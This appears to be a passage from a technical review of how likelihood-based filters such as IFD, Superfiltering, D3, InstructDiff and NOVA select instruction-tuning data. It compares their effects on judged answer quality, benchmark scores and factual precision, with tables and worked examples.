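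IFD compares two losses, so an unknown fact affects the score only if it changes one loss more than the other. Suppose the other 197 tokens have a loss of 0.8 nats each with the instruction and 1.0 without it. If the model doesn't know the fact, its three tokens have a loss of 6.0 nats each in both passes, and the perplexity ratio is 0.82. If the model does know the fact, the score depends on how the response is worded. Many responses restate the question, as in "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and a model that knows the fact can then predict it even without the instruction. The fact tokens then have about the same loss as the others, and the ratio is again 0.82. If the response doesn't restate the question, the model needs the instruction to recall the fact. The three tokens then have a loss of 0.8 nats each with the instruction and 6.0 without it, and the ratio falls to 0.76. An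 unknown fact can therefore raise IFD, but only when the response itself doesn't indicate what the question was.

### A filter model that knows much less

A very small filter model can test this on real data, because it knows far fewer facts than the model it selects data for. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to choose training data for LLaMA2 models with 7 and 13 billion, in order to save computing time. They first checked whether GPT-2 ranks examples as a large model does, using three datasets: Alpaca, a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, and WizardLM, which has more complex instructions.

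The table compares GPT-2's rankings with LLaMA2-7B's. The correlations are Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The last three columns give the share of examples that both models would select by IFD at each budget.

| Dataset | Perplexity correlation | IFD correlation | Overlap, top 5% | Overlap, top 10% | Overlap, top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
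| Alpaca | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| WizardLM 70k | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

These correlations are hard to explain if IFD mainly measures missing knowledge. LLaMA2-7B has learned many facts that GPT-2 has not. If such facts decided the ranking, examples containing them would score as hard with GPT-2 and easy with LLaMA2-7B, and the two rankings would differ. Since the rankings largely agree, most of the difficulty they share must come from something else. Li and colleagues suggest that small and large models learn from similar text and so approximate the same patterns of language, though the large model captures more detail.

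The kinds of task at each end of the ranking support this. With both models, requests to write stories rank near the top of Alpaca and requests to rewrite sentences rank near the bottom, as in the 2023 IFD rankings. A story is harder to predict than a rewritten sentence even for a model that has learned few facts.

The argument has two limits. Agreement between the models does not rule out facts that neither knows, since those would raise the loss for both. The models also agree least on the examples that the filter selects. At a budget of 5 percent, 58 to 76 percent of GPT-2's choices differed from those of LLaMA2-7B, although the overlap was still five to eight times that expected by chance. Some of these differences may reflect what each model knows.

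Size alone doesn't explain the disagreement either. On Alpaca, IFD scores from a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.69 with those from LLaMA2-7B, barely above the 0.68 for the smallest GPT-2. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached 0.80.

GPT-2 scored Alpaca in 8 minutes, compared with 161 minutes for LLaMA2-7B, and its scores still selected useful training sets. Li and colleagues trained both LLaMA2 models on the top 5, 10 and 15 percent of Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 218 test instructions with those of a model trained on the full dataset. The winning score is wins minus losses, divided by the number of instructions, plus 1, so a score above 1 favors the selected data. The 12 models trained on selected data scored from 1.01 to 1.19. Human judges preferred the 7B model trained on 5 percent of Alpaca in 50 of 100 cases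 and the full-data model in 32. With Alpaca-GPT4, the result was much closer, at 49 to 46.

Selection by LLaMA2-7B itself worked better than selection by GPT-2. On Alpaca, the winning scores against full-data training were 1.29 to 1.33 with LLaMA2-7B and 1.10 to 1.19 with GPT-2. Li and colleagues attribute this to the match between the filter model and the model they trained. LLaMA2-7B's scores therefore contain useful information that GPT-2's lack. That information could be about what LLaMA2-7B knows, but it could equally be about the wording or the tasks it finds difficult.

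Two of the benchmarks test factual knowledge more directly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the 7B models trained on selected data did worse than the full-data models in five of six comparisons, by up to 2.2 points, while the 13B models did better in all six. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, the models trained on selected data scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 3.8 points. These comparisons don't include a random subset of the same size as a control, so the changes may come from training on less data rather than from which examples GPT-2 selected.

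### Style changes the score while the facts stay the same

The arithmetic above assumed that a change of style could add 0.2 nats per token. Measurements by Ren and colleagues in their 2025 work on self-aligned perplexity suggest that this is realistic. They computed Mistral-7B's perplexity on several sets of responses to the same questions. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the perplexity was 4.48 for step-by-step responses and 5.55 for direct answers from GPT-4o. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, the figures were 4.29 and 6.28. These gaps are roughly 0.2 and 0.4 nats per token. The step-by-step responses also contain more explanation, so style may not account for the whole difference.

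Responses in a deliberately redundant style, which Mistral seldom uses itself, also had lower perplexity (4.94 on ECQA and 4.55 on PIQA) than the direct answers. Repetition makes text easier to predict because the restated content has already appeared in the response. A response can therefore have low perplexity without containing facts the model knows better.

Ren and colleagues also tested the same responses with a different prompt. When they added a direct answer to the prompt as an example of style, the perplexity of the redundant PIQA responses rose from 4.55 to 6.72, while that of the direct answers fell from 6.28 to 5.96, so the direct answers now had the lower perplexity. Because only the prompt had changed, this reversal cannot reflect a difference in what the model knew.

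Lower perplexity did not reliably lead to better training either. Ren and colleagues give three examples in which the set of responses with lower plain perplexity produced the less accurate model. In one, Llama 3 reached 49.5 percent on mathematics problems after training on Claude's direct answers (perplexity 1.84) and 56 percent after training on step-by-step answers (1.88). In another, Qwen 2.5 reached 41 percent on a tool-use task with step-by-step answers (3.02) and 46.1 percent with Claude's direct answers (3.14). Ren and colleagues chose these examples to show where plain perplexity fails, so the examples don't indicate how often it does. Step-by-step answers worked better in the first example and direct answers in the second, so always choosing the same style would not have picked the better set in both.

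The perplexity form of IFD should be less sensitive to style, because if an odd style adds the same loss with and without the instruction, that loss cancels out. The wording of the instruction can still affect it. Fu and colleagues saw a sharp drop when they replaced "average" with "mean", although this changed neither the task nor the knowledge it required.

### Responses with many valid wordings

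A response can also be surprising because the instruction allows many good ones. In their paper on the *D3* selection method, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a request for some common fruits. The response begins with apples but could equally have begun with bananas, so the first fruit has a high loss however much the model knows about fruit. A request for a random password is an extreme case, because no knowledge would make the next character predictable.

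Zhang and colleagues contrast this with tokens that surprise the model because it confidently expected something else. In one example, a user writes that it is already 8 p.m. and there is a lot of homework left. The response advises the user to go and study, but the model puts much of its probability on going to bed. They attribute such errors to weak instruction-following and argue that instruction tuning should focus on correcting them. Training hard on one arbitrary list of fruits, by contrast, could make the model's answers less varied.

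Their difficulty score separates the two cases by using entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For the token at position *t*, with loss $L_t$ and entropy $H_t$, the score is

$$\mathrm{UPD}_t = \sigma(L_t)\cdot\max\Bigl(1-\frac{H_t}{(\ln V)^{\beta}},\;0\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(L)=\frac{2}{1+e^{-L/\alpha}}-1$$

UPD stands for uncertainty-based prediction difficulty. *V* is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and α and β are constants the developer chooses. The function σ converts the loss to a number between 0 and 1. The second factor shrinks as entropy rises. A response's score is the average over its tokens.

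Suppose α and β are both 1 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. A password character drawn uniformly at random from 64 possibilities has a loss and an entropy of 4.16 nats each, and its UPD is 0.58. Another token might have the same loss but an entropy of only 0.5 nats, because the model gave a high probability to a different token. Its UPD is 0.92, although the two tokens are equally difficult by loss alone.

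The same correction affects unknown facts. Suppose a response gives a year of birth that the model doesn't know, and the year is a single token. If the model spreads its probability over 64 plausible years, the year scores 0.58, just like the password character. If it puts nearly all its probability on one wrong year, the year in the response scores much higher. UPD thus gives more weight to confident mistakes than to gaps in knowledge that already show up as uncertainty. The score doesn't show whether a confident mistake comes from misreading the instruction or from a false belief about the world.

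D3 also has a second language model rate each pair for fluency, accuracy and clarity, to keep out faulty responses. D3 then multiplies this rating by the UPD score and by the distance to the nearest example already chosen, and repeatedly picks the pair with the highest product. Zhang and colleagues tested D3 by training LLaMA2-7B on 5 percent of Alpaca and having a larger model judge the answers to about 1,000 instructions. On the same kind of winning score as before, D3 reached 1.27, compared with 1.08 without the difficulty score. Removing difficulty also lowered the winning score from 1.19 to 1.03 on Alpaca-GPT4 and from 1.11 to 1.01 on WizardLM. The difficulty score helped, but the test removed it instead of replacing it with plain loss, so it is still uncertain whether the entropy correction helps.

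Choosing the examples with the highest perplexity gave a winning score of 0.19 on Alpaca, compared with 0.97 for random choice. This suggests that the highest-perplexity responses include many errors, odd fragments and arbitrary wordings, and that high perplexity doesn't mostly indicate new and useful knowledge.

IFD performed poorly on a dataset of 64,881 examples from Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping service, where the task is to write sales scripts from product information. At a budget of 10 percent, IFD had an overall winning score of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for selecting the highest-perplexity examples, 0.93 for random selection and 1.11 for D3. A product can have many good sales scripts, so high IFD may be a poor guide to which examples are worth learning from there. The Taobao data also differ from Alpaca in source and quality, which could also explain the result.

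### Where likelihood does track knowledge

The best evidence that likelihood can indicate what a model knows comes from Wang and colleagues. Their method, CogCalib, uses the likelihood threshold described earlier to identify known examples during training and limit the overconfidence they cause. The model answers a small calibration set drawn from the training data, and CogCalib picks the threshold that best separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. It repeats this as training proceeds because the likelihoods change.

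The threshold was correct about 99 percent of the time on multiple-choice questions but only about 84 percent of the time on the two open-ended datasets, HotpotQA (general knowledge) and MedMCQA (medicine). On the open-ended datasets, it misclassified about 20 percent of known examples as unknown, but only 9 to 12 percent of unknown examples as known. We would expect this pattern if a model often knows the answer but would have worded it differently.

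A missing fact is much easier to detect from perplexity when the answer is short. In a four-token answer with three fact tokens, raising the loss on each fact token from 0.8 to 6.0 nats raises the average by 3.9 nats and the perplexity from 2.23 to about 110. The same change to three tokens in the 200-token response raised the average by only 0.078 nats. A change of style that adds 0.2 nats per token would therefore outweigh the missing fact in the 200-token response, but would be minor in the four-token answer. The four-token answer also leaves little room for alternative wordings.

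With multiple choice, likelihood and correctness are almost the same measurement. If a question has two options and the model puts all its probability on them, its most probable answer is right exactly when the correct option has a probability above 0.5, which means a loss below 0.69 nats. A threshold on the loss will therefore almost always match whether the model answers correctly. An accuracy of 99 percent on such questions is little evidence of how well the method would work on an essay.

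Even with short open-ended answers, likelihood separated known from unknown examples well only after brief training had adapted the model to the answers' style. Wang and colleagues report that this training raised AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, from 0.73 to 0.89 on HotpotQA and from 0.71 to 0.91 on MedMCQA. An off-the-shelf filter model such as GPT-2 has had no such training, so it is closer to the model before adaptation. The brief training in the original IFD pipeline may help somewhat, but it covers a mixture of formats, so the model cannot adapt to a single one.

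Likelihood therefore carries information about what a model knows, and it carries more when facts make up more of the response. A perplexity filter could separate known from unknown facts well in a dataset of short trivia answers in a uniform format. It is much less able to do so in Alpaca, which includes stories, lists and rewritten sentences. The NOVA paper includes a more direct test for instruction data, using perplexity as the familiarity measure in a filter meant to reduce hallucination.

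### What a high IFD mixes together

IFD is high whenever the instruction makes the response only slightly easier to predict. This is true of at least four kinds of example, which cannot be distinguished by IFD alone. Each kind needs a different additional check.

| Kind of example | Why the instruction helps so little | What could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended task, such as a story | It allows many responses, and this is just one of them | High entropy in the model's predictions |
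| Mismatched pair | The response answers a different or only loosely related request | A second model's judgment of the pair |
| Unusual style | The instruction leads the model to expect the content in other words | A second score with an example of the same style in the prompt |
| Unknown facts | The model understands the question but can't recall the answer | Repeated questioning, as in SliCK |

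The cut-off at 1 removes only some of the mismatched pairs, and none of these studies measured how common each kind is in a real selection. On Alpaca, many requests for stories and lists rank near the top, which suggests that open-ended tasks make up a large part of the selection. Unknown facts probably matter most in short factual answers that don't restate the question, because the instruction would make those answers easy to predict if the model knew the facts.

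A response can have a low IFD even if the model doesn't know the facts in it. Suppose the instruction is to correct the grammar of a sentence about an obscure chemist. The response repeats the chemist's name and birthplace, which the model has never learned but can copy from the instruction. The IFD is very low, so the filter would probably discard the pair, while a story built entirely from familiar facts could rank near the top.

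## Selection experiments judged by answer quality

In most experiments on likelihood filters, researchers trained one model on a selected subset and another on different data, then asked a judge which model gave better answers. They recorded little about false statements and almost nothing about confidence, but some also ran factual benchmarks or compared their filters with random selection, and those results are relevant to hallucination.

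### The original IFD runs

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the 5 percent of Alpaca examples with the highest IFD, about 2,600 in all. They compared it with the official Alpaca model, which is LLaMA-7B trained on all 52,002 examples. They also trained a model on the top 10 percent of WizardLM, about 6,400 examples, and compared it with one they had trained on the full set. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to roughly 1,000 instructions from 1 to 10. It scored each pair of answers in both orders, to offset any preference for one position. The models trained on selected data did better in both comparisons.

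Human judges also preferred the models trained on selected data, though only narrowly for WizardLM. Three people compared answers to 100 instructions, and the majority decided each case. The model trained on selected Alpaca data had 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses, and the one trained on selected WizardLM data had 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses.

On factual benchmarks, however, the same models did worse than the full-data models. With Alpaca, TruthfulQA fell from 39.55 to 38.33 and MMLU from 41.73 to 36.51. With WizardLM, TruthfulQA fell from 42.90 to 41.41 and MMLU from 37.75 to 33.08. Training on hard examples may have made the models less truthful, but having less data could also have lowered the scores, since the selected sets were 10 to 20 times smaller. Li and colleagues also trained models on 5 percent of Alpaca chosen in other ways, which helps separate the two effects. The last column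 shows how the high-IFD model did against each of these models when people judged the answers.

| Training data | MMLU | TruthfulQA | High-IFD model's wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 41.73 | 39.55 | 49, 25, 26 |
| Highest IFD, 5% | 36.51 | 38.33 | – |
| Random, 5% | 32.90 | 36.67 | 58, 23, 19 |
| Spread across clusters, 5% | 29.19 | 36.04 | 61, 21, 18 |
| Lowest IFD, 5% | 34.83 | 35.25 | 87, 8, 5 |
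| Highest loss, 5% | 35.41 | 26.67 | 76, 15, 9 |

The random subset lost more than the high-IFD subset on both benchmarks, so the drops seem to come from training on less data, and IFD selection avoided part of the loss. The drops also depend on the base model. When Li and colleagues trained LLaMA2-13B on 5 percent of Alpaca, MMLU rose from 54.05 to 55.65 and TruthfulQA from 41.49 to 42.82.

People preferred the high-IFD model to the low-IFD one by 87 votes to 5, but the two differed much less on benchmarks. Averaged over four benchmarks, the high-IFD model scored 52.06, the low-IFD model 50.77, and a model trained on randomly selected examples 50.61. Low-IFD examples in Alpaca are mostly small edits to a sentence, so a model trained on them probably gives short answers. People may dislike such answers even if they contain no more errors than longer ones.

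Selecting the responses with the highest loss had the largest effect on truthfulness, lowering the TruthfulQA score by 10 points compared with random selection, although the MMLU score was higher. This is some evidence that training on surprising responses makes a model repeat more falsehoods, but the result comes from a single run. The same model also lost about 4 points on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, so the data may have harmed the model more generally.

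Neither MMLU nor TruthfulQA measures calibration, because neither compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. A model could do worse on TruthfulQA and still become better calibrated if its confidence in its wrong answers fell far enough.

### Comparisons with random selection

Random subsets of equal size are a better control than a full-data model, and two later studies used them with a range of datasets.

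In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested filters on much larger pools than earlier work had used. Their full pool had 5.8 million examples from the sources behind Tülu 2, an openly documented instruction-tuned model, and they drew a smaller pool of 200,000 from it. They trained Llama 2 7B on the selected data and tested it on seven tasks, including MMLU, mathematics, coding, reading comprehension and AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges open-ended answers. They also selected examples at random, either from the whole pool or, in a balanced version, in equal numbers from each source where possible. The best method, RDS+, selects examples whose internal representations in the model resemble those of sample questions from the target tasks.

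The first three score columns show averages over the seven tasks. The last three show separate results for the largest selection (326,000 examples).

| Selection | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8M | 326,000 from 5.8M | AlpacaEval | MMLU | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 | 33.9 | 52.2 | 81.5 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 | 43.2 | 51.5 | 87.9 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 | 5.6 | 49.1 | 80.3 |
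| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 | 20.7 | 53.1 | 86.2 |
| Highest IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 | 57.4 | 45.7 | 17.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 45.6 | 50.2 | 89.0 |

All three likelihood filters had lower average scores than both kinds of random selection at every size. In most cases the gap is too large to attribute to chance, though the random scores are averages of three runs and the others come from single runs. Random selection is a fairer comparison for the filters than RDS+, which had the advantage of using sample questions from the tasks.

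Selection by IFD and by highest perplexity did worse with a larger pool. The average for highest perplexity fell from 34.2 to 30.4 when the pool grew from 200,000 to 5.8 million examples. In a larger pool, a filter can pick examples with more extreme scores, which helps only if the most extreme examples are also the most useful.

IFD beat every other method in the table on AlpacaEval but scored only 17.0 on SQuAD, a reading test with short answers taken from a passage. Without SQuAD, its average would be 38.9, compared with 40.8 for balanced random selection, which reduces the gap from about 12 points to 2. A model trained on long conversational answers probably fails to give the short answers that SQuAD requires. Ivison and colleagues attribute the pattern to the sources each filter favors, including ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and FLAN, a collection of conventional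 language tasks rewritten as instructions. They link perplexity to ShareGPT and IFD to FLAN, but their explanation of the AlpacaEval scores only makes sense if those links are reversed.

On MMLU, IFD selection scored about 4 points above random selection in the 2023 Alpaca experiment but about 6 points below it here. Most of the 5.8 million examples come from FLAN and a related dataset, so random selection supplies many short academic questions, which are much rarer in Alpaca. A change in MMLU score after IFD selection may therefore reflect the mix of formats in the pool and is not good evidence of a change in the model's knowledge.

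In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) varied the dataset and the number of examples selected. They trained LLaMA-7B on selections from four datasets: Dolly (15,000 examples written by people), Alpaca (52,000), a reduced version of FLAN (88,000) and Evol-Instruct (196,000). They tested IFD, two methods that rate each example's quality, and one that keeps the longest responses. They compared each method with three random subsets of the same size, in more than 60 configurations.

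On AlpacaEval, only DEITA, which combines quality ratings with a check for variety, beat random selection consistently. IFD was the best method on Dolly at a small budget and the worst at a budget of 10,000 examples. That reversal calls for some caution, because any two subsets of 10,000 from a dataset of 15,000 share at least half their examples, which limits how much the methods can differ.

The ranking of methods also depended on the test. On MMLU, random selection did worst with all four datasets, but it was competitive when scores were averaged over a wider set of benchmarks. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognize the response that follows an instruction, training on the full dataset beat training on either selected or random subsets.

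Selection also does not always save computing time. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that the original IFD procedure took 855 minutes of rented computing time on Alpaca and cost $111, while training on all of Alpaca took 120 minutes and cost $16. Using a small filter model such as GPT-2 reduces the cost of selection, but choosing a random subset costs almost nothing.

### Whether hard or easy examples help

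IFD and perplexity filters can keep either low-scoring or high-scoring examples. In *InstructDiff*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested selection by low, middle and high perplexity on four kinds of task. They drew 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and from datasets on mathematics, medicine and code, then selected 10 percent for training (20 percent for code). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics data and LLaMA3-8B on the rest. The table gives the average score in each domain. The scores for general instructions are low because they average two win rates against strong reference models.

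| Selection | General | Mathematics | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.81 | 25.80 | 46.76 | 40.8 |
| Lowest perplexity | 5.66 | 27.04 | 49.81 | 40.3 |
| Middle perplexity | 4.88 | 25.65 | 42.43 | 41.3 |
| Highest perplexity | 5.63 | 22.83 | 50.50 | 39.7 |
| Highest IFD | 6.52 | 21.99 | 44.59 | 37.1 |
| Longest responses | 6.98 | 18.78 | 38.85 | 43.0 |
| InstructDiff | 7.47 | 31.63 | 56.42 | 45.1 |
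| All 10,000 | 4.93 | 27.05 | 53.14 | 43.0 |

IFD beat random selection on general instructions but did worse than random selection in the other three domains. Similarly, in the 2023 study, the model trained on selected Alpaca data did well on most types of question but not on mathematics and coding. One reason may be that IFD selects less varied instructions. In the mathematics data, its selected instructions had only 107 distinct verb-object pairs, compared with 406 for InstructDiff.

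With plain perplexity, the choice between easy and hard examples mattered most in mathematics, where training on the lowest-perplexity examples gave a score about 4 points higher than training on the highest-perplexity ones. In the other domains, the difference was less than a point. As an indication of the noise, when Su and colleagues repeated their own method on mathematics with five random seeds, the average scores had a standard deviation of 0.92.

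The result for high perplexity on Alpaca is hard to reconcile with the D3 experiments, in which the same kind of selection did far worse than random selection. The two studies used different models, pool sizes and judges, and neither explains the discrepancy.

InstructDiff itself uses the change in entropy that a little training causes. Su and colleagues first train the base model on a random 10 percent of the pool. They call this step calibration, but it has nothing to do with matching confidence to accuracy. For each response, they then compute the average entropy of the next-token predictions under both models and subtract:

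$$\Delta H = H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{tuned}}$$

If the entropy on a response falls from 1.20 to 0.80 nats per token, $\Delta H$ is 0.40. If it rises from 0.90 to 0.95, $\Delta H$ is −0.05. InstructDiff discards the tenth of examples whose loss changed most in each direction, then keeps the remaining examples with the lowest $\Delta H$, so it would choose the second response over the first.

In every domain Su and colleagues tested, the tenth of examples with the lowest $\Delta H$ gave better results than the middle or highest tenth. The scores for the lowest, middle and highest tenths were 7.47, 5.64 and 4.87 on general instructions and 31.63, 26.80 and 22.13 in mathematics. They describe the result as a contrast in which reasoning tasks favor a rise in entropy and general tasks favor a fall. The contrast mostly reflects the data, because brief training lowered entropy on almost all the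 Alpaca and medical examples but on only about half the mathematics examples. General tasks therefore favor the examples on which training lowers entropy least.

Of the results in these studies, this one is the most closely related to confidence, because lower entropy means the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Selecting examples with a low $\Delta H$ might make the model's predictions narrow less during training. But Su and colleagues measured entropy on responses written by others, before the final training, and did not compare the final model's confidence with its accuracy. Narrower predictions would also be an improvement if the model had become right more often.

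A likelihood filter can also lose its advantage over random selection when the pool changes. With the pool of 10,000 Alpaca examples, Superfiltering, the version of IFD that uses GPT-2, scored 7.35 on general instructions, and random selection scored 3.81. With a pool of 52,000, Superfiltering scored 6.61 and random selection scored 7.20.

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, question whether difficult examples are useful by measuring how much each example helps with others. They put a candidate example in the prompt and recompute the IFD of several related but varied instructions, called probes. If a probe's IFD falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the candidate's influence on it is 0.15. The final score gives more weight to influence on probes that are less similar to the candidate, and they skip candidates too similar to examples already chosen.

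Han and Huang's selection score and IFD produced models of similar quality when each was used to select 10 percent of Alpaca-GPT4 or WizardLM. Han and Huang trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on each selection, and GPT-4.1-mini compared the results with models trained on the full data. On a winning score where 1 is a tie with the full-data model, IFD scored between 1.19 and 1.29 and their method between 1.17 and 1.31. Their method scored higher than IFD in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. The comparison did not include random subsets as a control.

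Han and Huang state that difficulty is negatively correlated with influence, but the rank correlations they report are positive (0.39 for Alpaca-GPT4 and 0.26 for WizardLM). Difficult examples therefore tend to be slightly more helpful. However, the two scores mostly rank different examples highest. The top tenths by IFD and by influence shared 10 percent of their examples on Alpaca-GPT4 and 14 percent on WizardLM, compared with 10 percent expected by chance.

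### What judges reward

Han and Huang's results also suggest that some of IFD's success with judges comes from longer answers. They report AlpacaEval win rates with and without an adjustment for answer length. For Llama trained on WizardLM, IFD selection raised the unadjusted win rate from 6.02 to 6.34 compared with full-data training, but lowered the adjusted rate from 14.75 to 12.82. For Mistral on WizardLM, the unadjusted rate rose from 4.60 to 5.84 and the adjusted rate fell from 10.77 to 9.91. Llama trained on Alpaca-GPT4 improved on both measures. For Mistral on Alpaca-GPT4, the unadjusted rate again rose and the adjusted rate fell, but the full-data figures are identical to Llama's, which may be a copying error.

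Training on long responses can improve a model's score even after the score is adjusted for length. In Su and colleagues' tests on general instructions, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 5.44 for random selection, 10.75 for IFD and 11.04 for keeping the longest responses. Long responses may teach a model to give more detail or a clearer structure, which a judge could prefer at any length. IFD tends to favor long, open-ended responses, so it could make gains on such tests even if difficulty itself weren't useful.

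A preference for detail matters for hallucination because a more detailed answer makes more claims, and Min and colleagues found that later claims in an answer are less often true. A model could therefore win more comparisons while its factual precision fell. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider accuracy, but it gave an overall score instead of checking each claim against a source, so an invented date in an otherwise helpful answer may lower the score only slightly or not at all.

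Judged comparisons are even less informative about calibration. A judge sees the text of an answer but not the probabilities the model assigned to it, and might prefer a direct answer to a hedged one even when the hedging is justified. The main results of all these studies are win rates and task scores, not ECE or factual precision.

Researchers could add ECE to multiple-choice benchmarks with little extra work. Software that scores a question by comparing the probabilities of the answer options already has a confidence for the chosen option and a record of whether it was right. Open-ended answers would take more work because someone would have to check each claim and obtain a confidence for it.

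## Filters compared on hallucination benchmarks

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, checked individual claims in answers from models trained on IFD-selected data. They were testing their own filter, NOVA, which keeps examples whose content the target model already seems to know. Few other published figures exist for factual precision after likelihood-based selection, so conclusions about it depend heavily on the design of these experiments.

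High-quality responses often come from experts or stronger models and go into advanced detail. Si and colleagues warn that filters like IFD, which are built to find such responses, may fill the training set with facts the target model doesn't know and so encourage hallucination. They developed NOVA to address this risk.

### How NOVA measures familiarity

NOVA first samples ten answers to each instruction from the target's base model at a temperature of 0.7, with a few solved examples in the prompt to keep the answers coherent. It then calculates two measures from these answers.

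The first is how widely the ten answers spread. The model's final-layer internal vector at the last token of each answer serves as a summary of that answer's meaning. Si and colleagues treat the ten vectors as draws from a multivariate normal distribution and calculate its differential entropy, which is higher when the vectors lie further apart:

$$F_{\text{ins}} = \tfrac12 \ln\det\Sigma + \tfrac{d}{2}(\ln 2\pi + 1)$$

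Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors and *d* is their number of dimensions. The formula doesn't work as written, because ten vectors can't spread in all 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-3-8B's internal state, so the determinant is zero and its logarithm is undefined. The paper's simplified version replaces $\ln\det\Sigma$ with the sum of Σ's eigenvalues, although an exact simplification would sum their logarithms. The sum of the eigenvalues is the total variance of the ten vectors, which is a usable measure of spread. A low value means that the answers agree, which Si and colleagues take as a sign that the model learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining.

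The second measure, $F_{\text{res}}$, compares the model's ten answers with the target response from the dataset. A small language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then tests the target against every answer in the same way. The target joins the group in which it matches the largest share of answers, and $F_{\text{res}}$ is that group's share of all ten. Suppose the groups contain six, three and one answers. If the target matches five of the six and none of the others, it joins the first group, and $F_{\text{res}}$ is 0.6. If it also matches the single answer in the last group, it joins that group instead, because it matches all of that group but only five-sixths of the first, and $F_{\text{res}}$ falls to 0.1.

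The familiarity score is the second measure divided by the first:

$$F_{\text{familiarity}} = \frac{F_{\text{res}}}{F_{\text{ins}}}$$

With ten answers, $F_{\text{res}}$ can take only eleven values, so thousands of Alpaca examples must tie on it. The spread of the answers then determines the order of the tied examples. But if none of the ten answers means the same as the target response, the score is zero regardless of the spread.

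This filter is closer to SliCK than to perplexity because it samples answers from the model and compares meanings. It needs about 520,000 sampled answers for Alpaca, compared with 8.8 million for SliCK, but still takes far more compute than IFD. Unlike SliCK, it doesn't check whether anything is true, so it counts a false response as familiar if the model gives the same false answer.

Familiarity also depends on how many good answers an instruction allows. The Alpaca example with the highest familiarity is a request for the opposite of "assured", and the response is "Doubtful." The one with the lowest is a request for five songs for a summer party. A model could name hundreds of suitable songs and still never produce the same five. NOVA's familiarity score therefore tends to reject open-ended tasks, while IFD tends to keep them. NOVA may reduce hallucination partly by changing the mix of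 tasks and not only by removing unknown facts.

In early experiments, selecting examples by familiarity alone reduced hallucination but made the model worse at following instructions. Si and colleagues therefore added a 0.3-billion-parameter quality model. They trained it on 3,751 Alpaca pairs that language experts had revised, using the amount of editing as the signal of quality. NOVA ranks all examples by familiarity and by quality, averages the two ranks, and keeps the top 5, 10 or 15 percent. The Alpaca example with the best average rank asks for a small Python dictionary in JSON format. The instruction contains nearly the whole response, so an IFD filter would probably discard this example.

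### Factual precision after IFD and NOVA selection

In their main experiments, Si and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B on selections from Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4. Each model wrote 500 short biographies, which they scored for factual precision with the FActScore procedure. They used a similar procedure to score responses to 120 prompts about objects and 120 about concepts from LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long, detailed answers. The models answered every biography request, so refusals cannot explain the differences in biography precision.

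| Training data | Alpaca: biographies | Alpaca: LongFact | Alpaca-GPT4: biographies | Alpaca-GPT4: LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 82.6 |
| IFD, 5% | 48.1 | 83.9 | 46.7 | 82.0 |
| IFD, 10% | 43.2 | 82.8 | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| IFD, 15% | 42.2 | 82.7 | 42.9 | 82.8 |
| NOVA, 5% | 50.3 | 87.6 | 50.5 | 87.7 |
| NOVA, 10% | 46.8 | 85.4 | 48.1 | 86.2 |
| NOVA, 15% | 45.9 | 85.1 | 46.9 | 85.3 |

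NOVA had higher precision than IFD in every comparison, by 2 to 6 points. But IFD selection did not generally make the models less accurate than training on the full dataset did. Biography precision rose in five of the six IFD runs and fell by 0.2 points in the other. LongFact precision rose slightly in two runs and fell by up to 0.6 points in four. These are single scores without error estimates, so the smallest differences may be noise.

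The pattern was similar with two other 7-billion-parameter base models, the original LLaMA and Qwen-2, both trained on Alpaca. IFD selection raised biography precision in all six runs, by 0.6 to 4.2 points, and raised LongFact precision in five. These results therefore give little support to the warning that quality filters encourage hallucination, at least for IFD compared with full-data training. Si and colleagues cite the original IFD paper by Li and colleagues, which uses the ratio of losses, so the results may not carry over to the perplexity form of IFD.

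Precision leaves out how much a model writes, however. Si and colleagues also report the average number of claims per biography, and multiplying that number by precision gives a rough count of true and false claims. (It is rough because precision is an average over biographies of different lengths.)

| Training data | Claims per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, all | 17.1 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
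| Alpaca, IFD 5% | 21.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Alpaca, NOVA 5% | 17.9 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, all | 32.0 | 13.4 | 18.6 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, IFD 5% | 39.2 | 18.3 | 20.9 |
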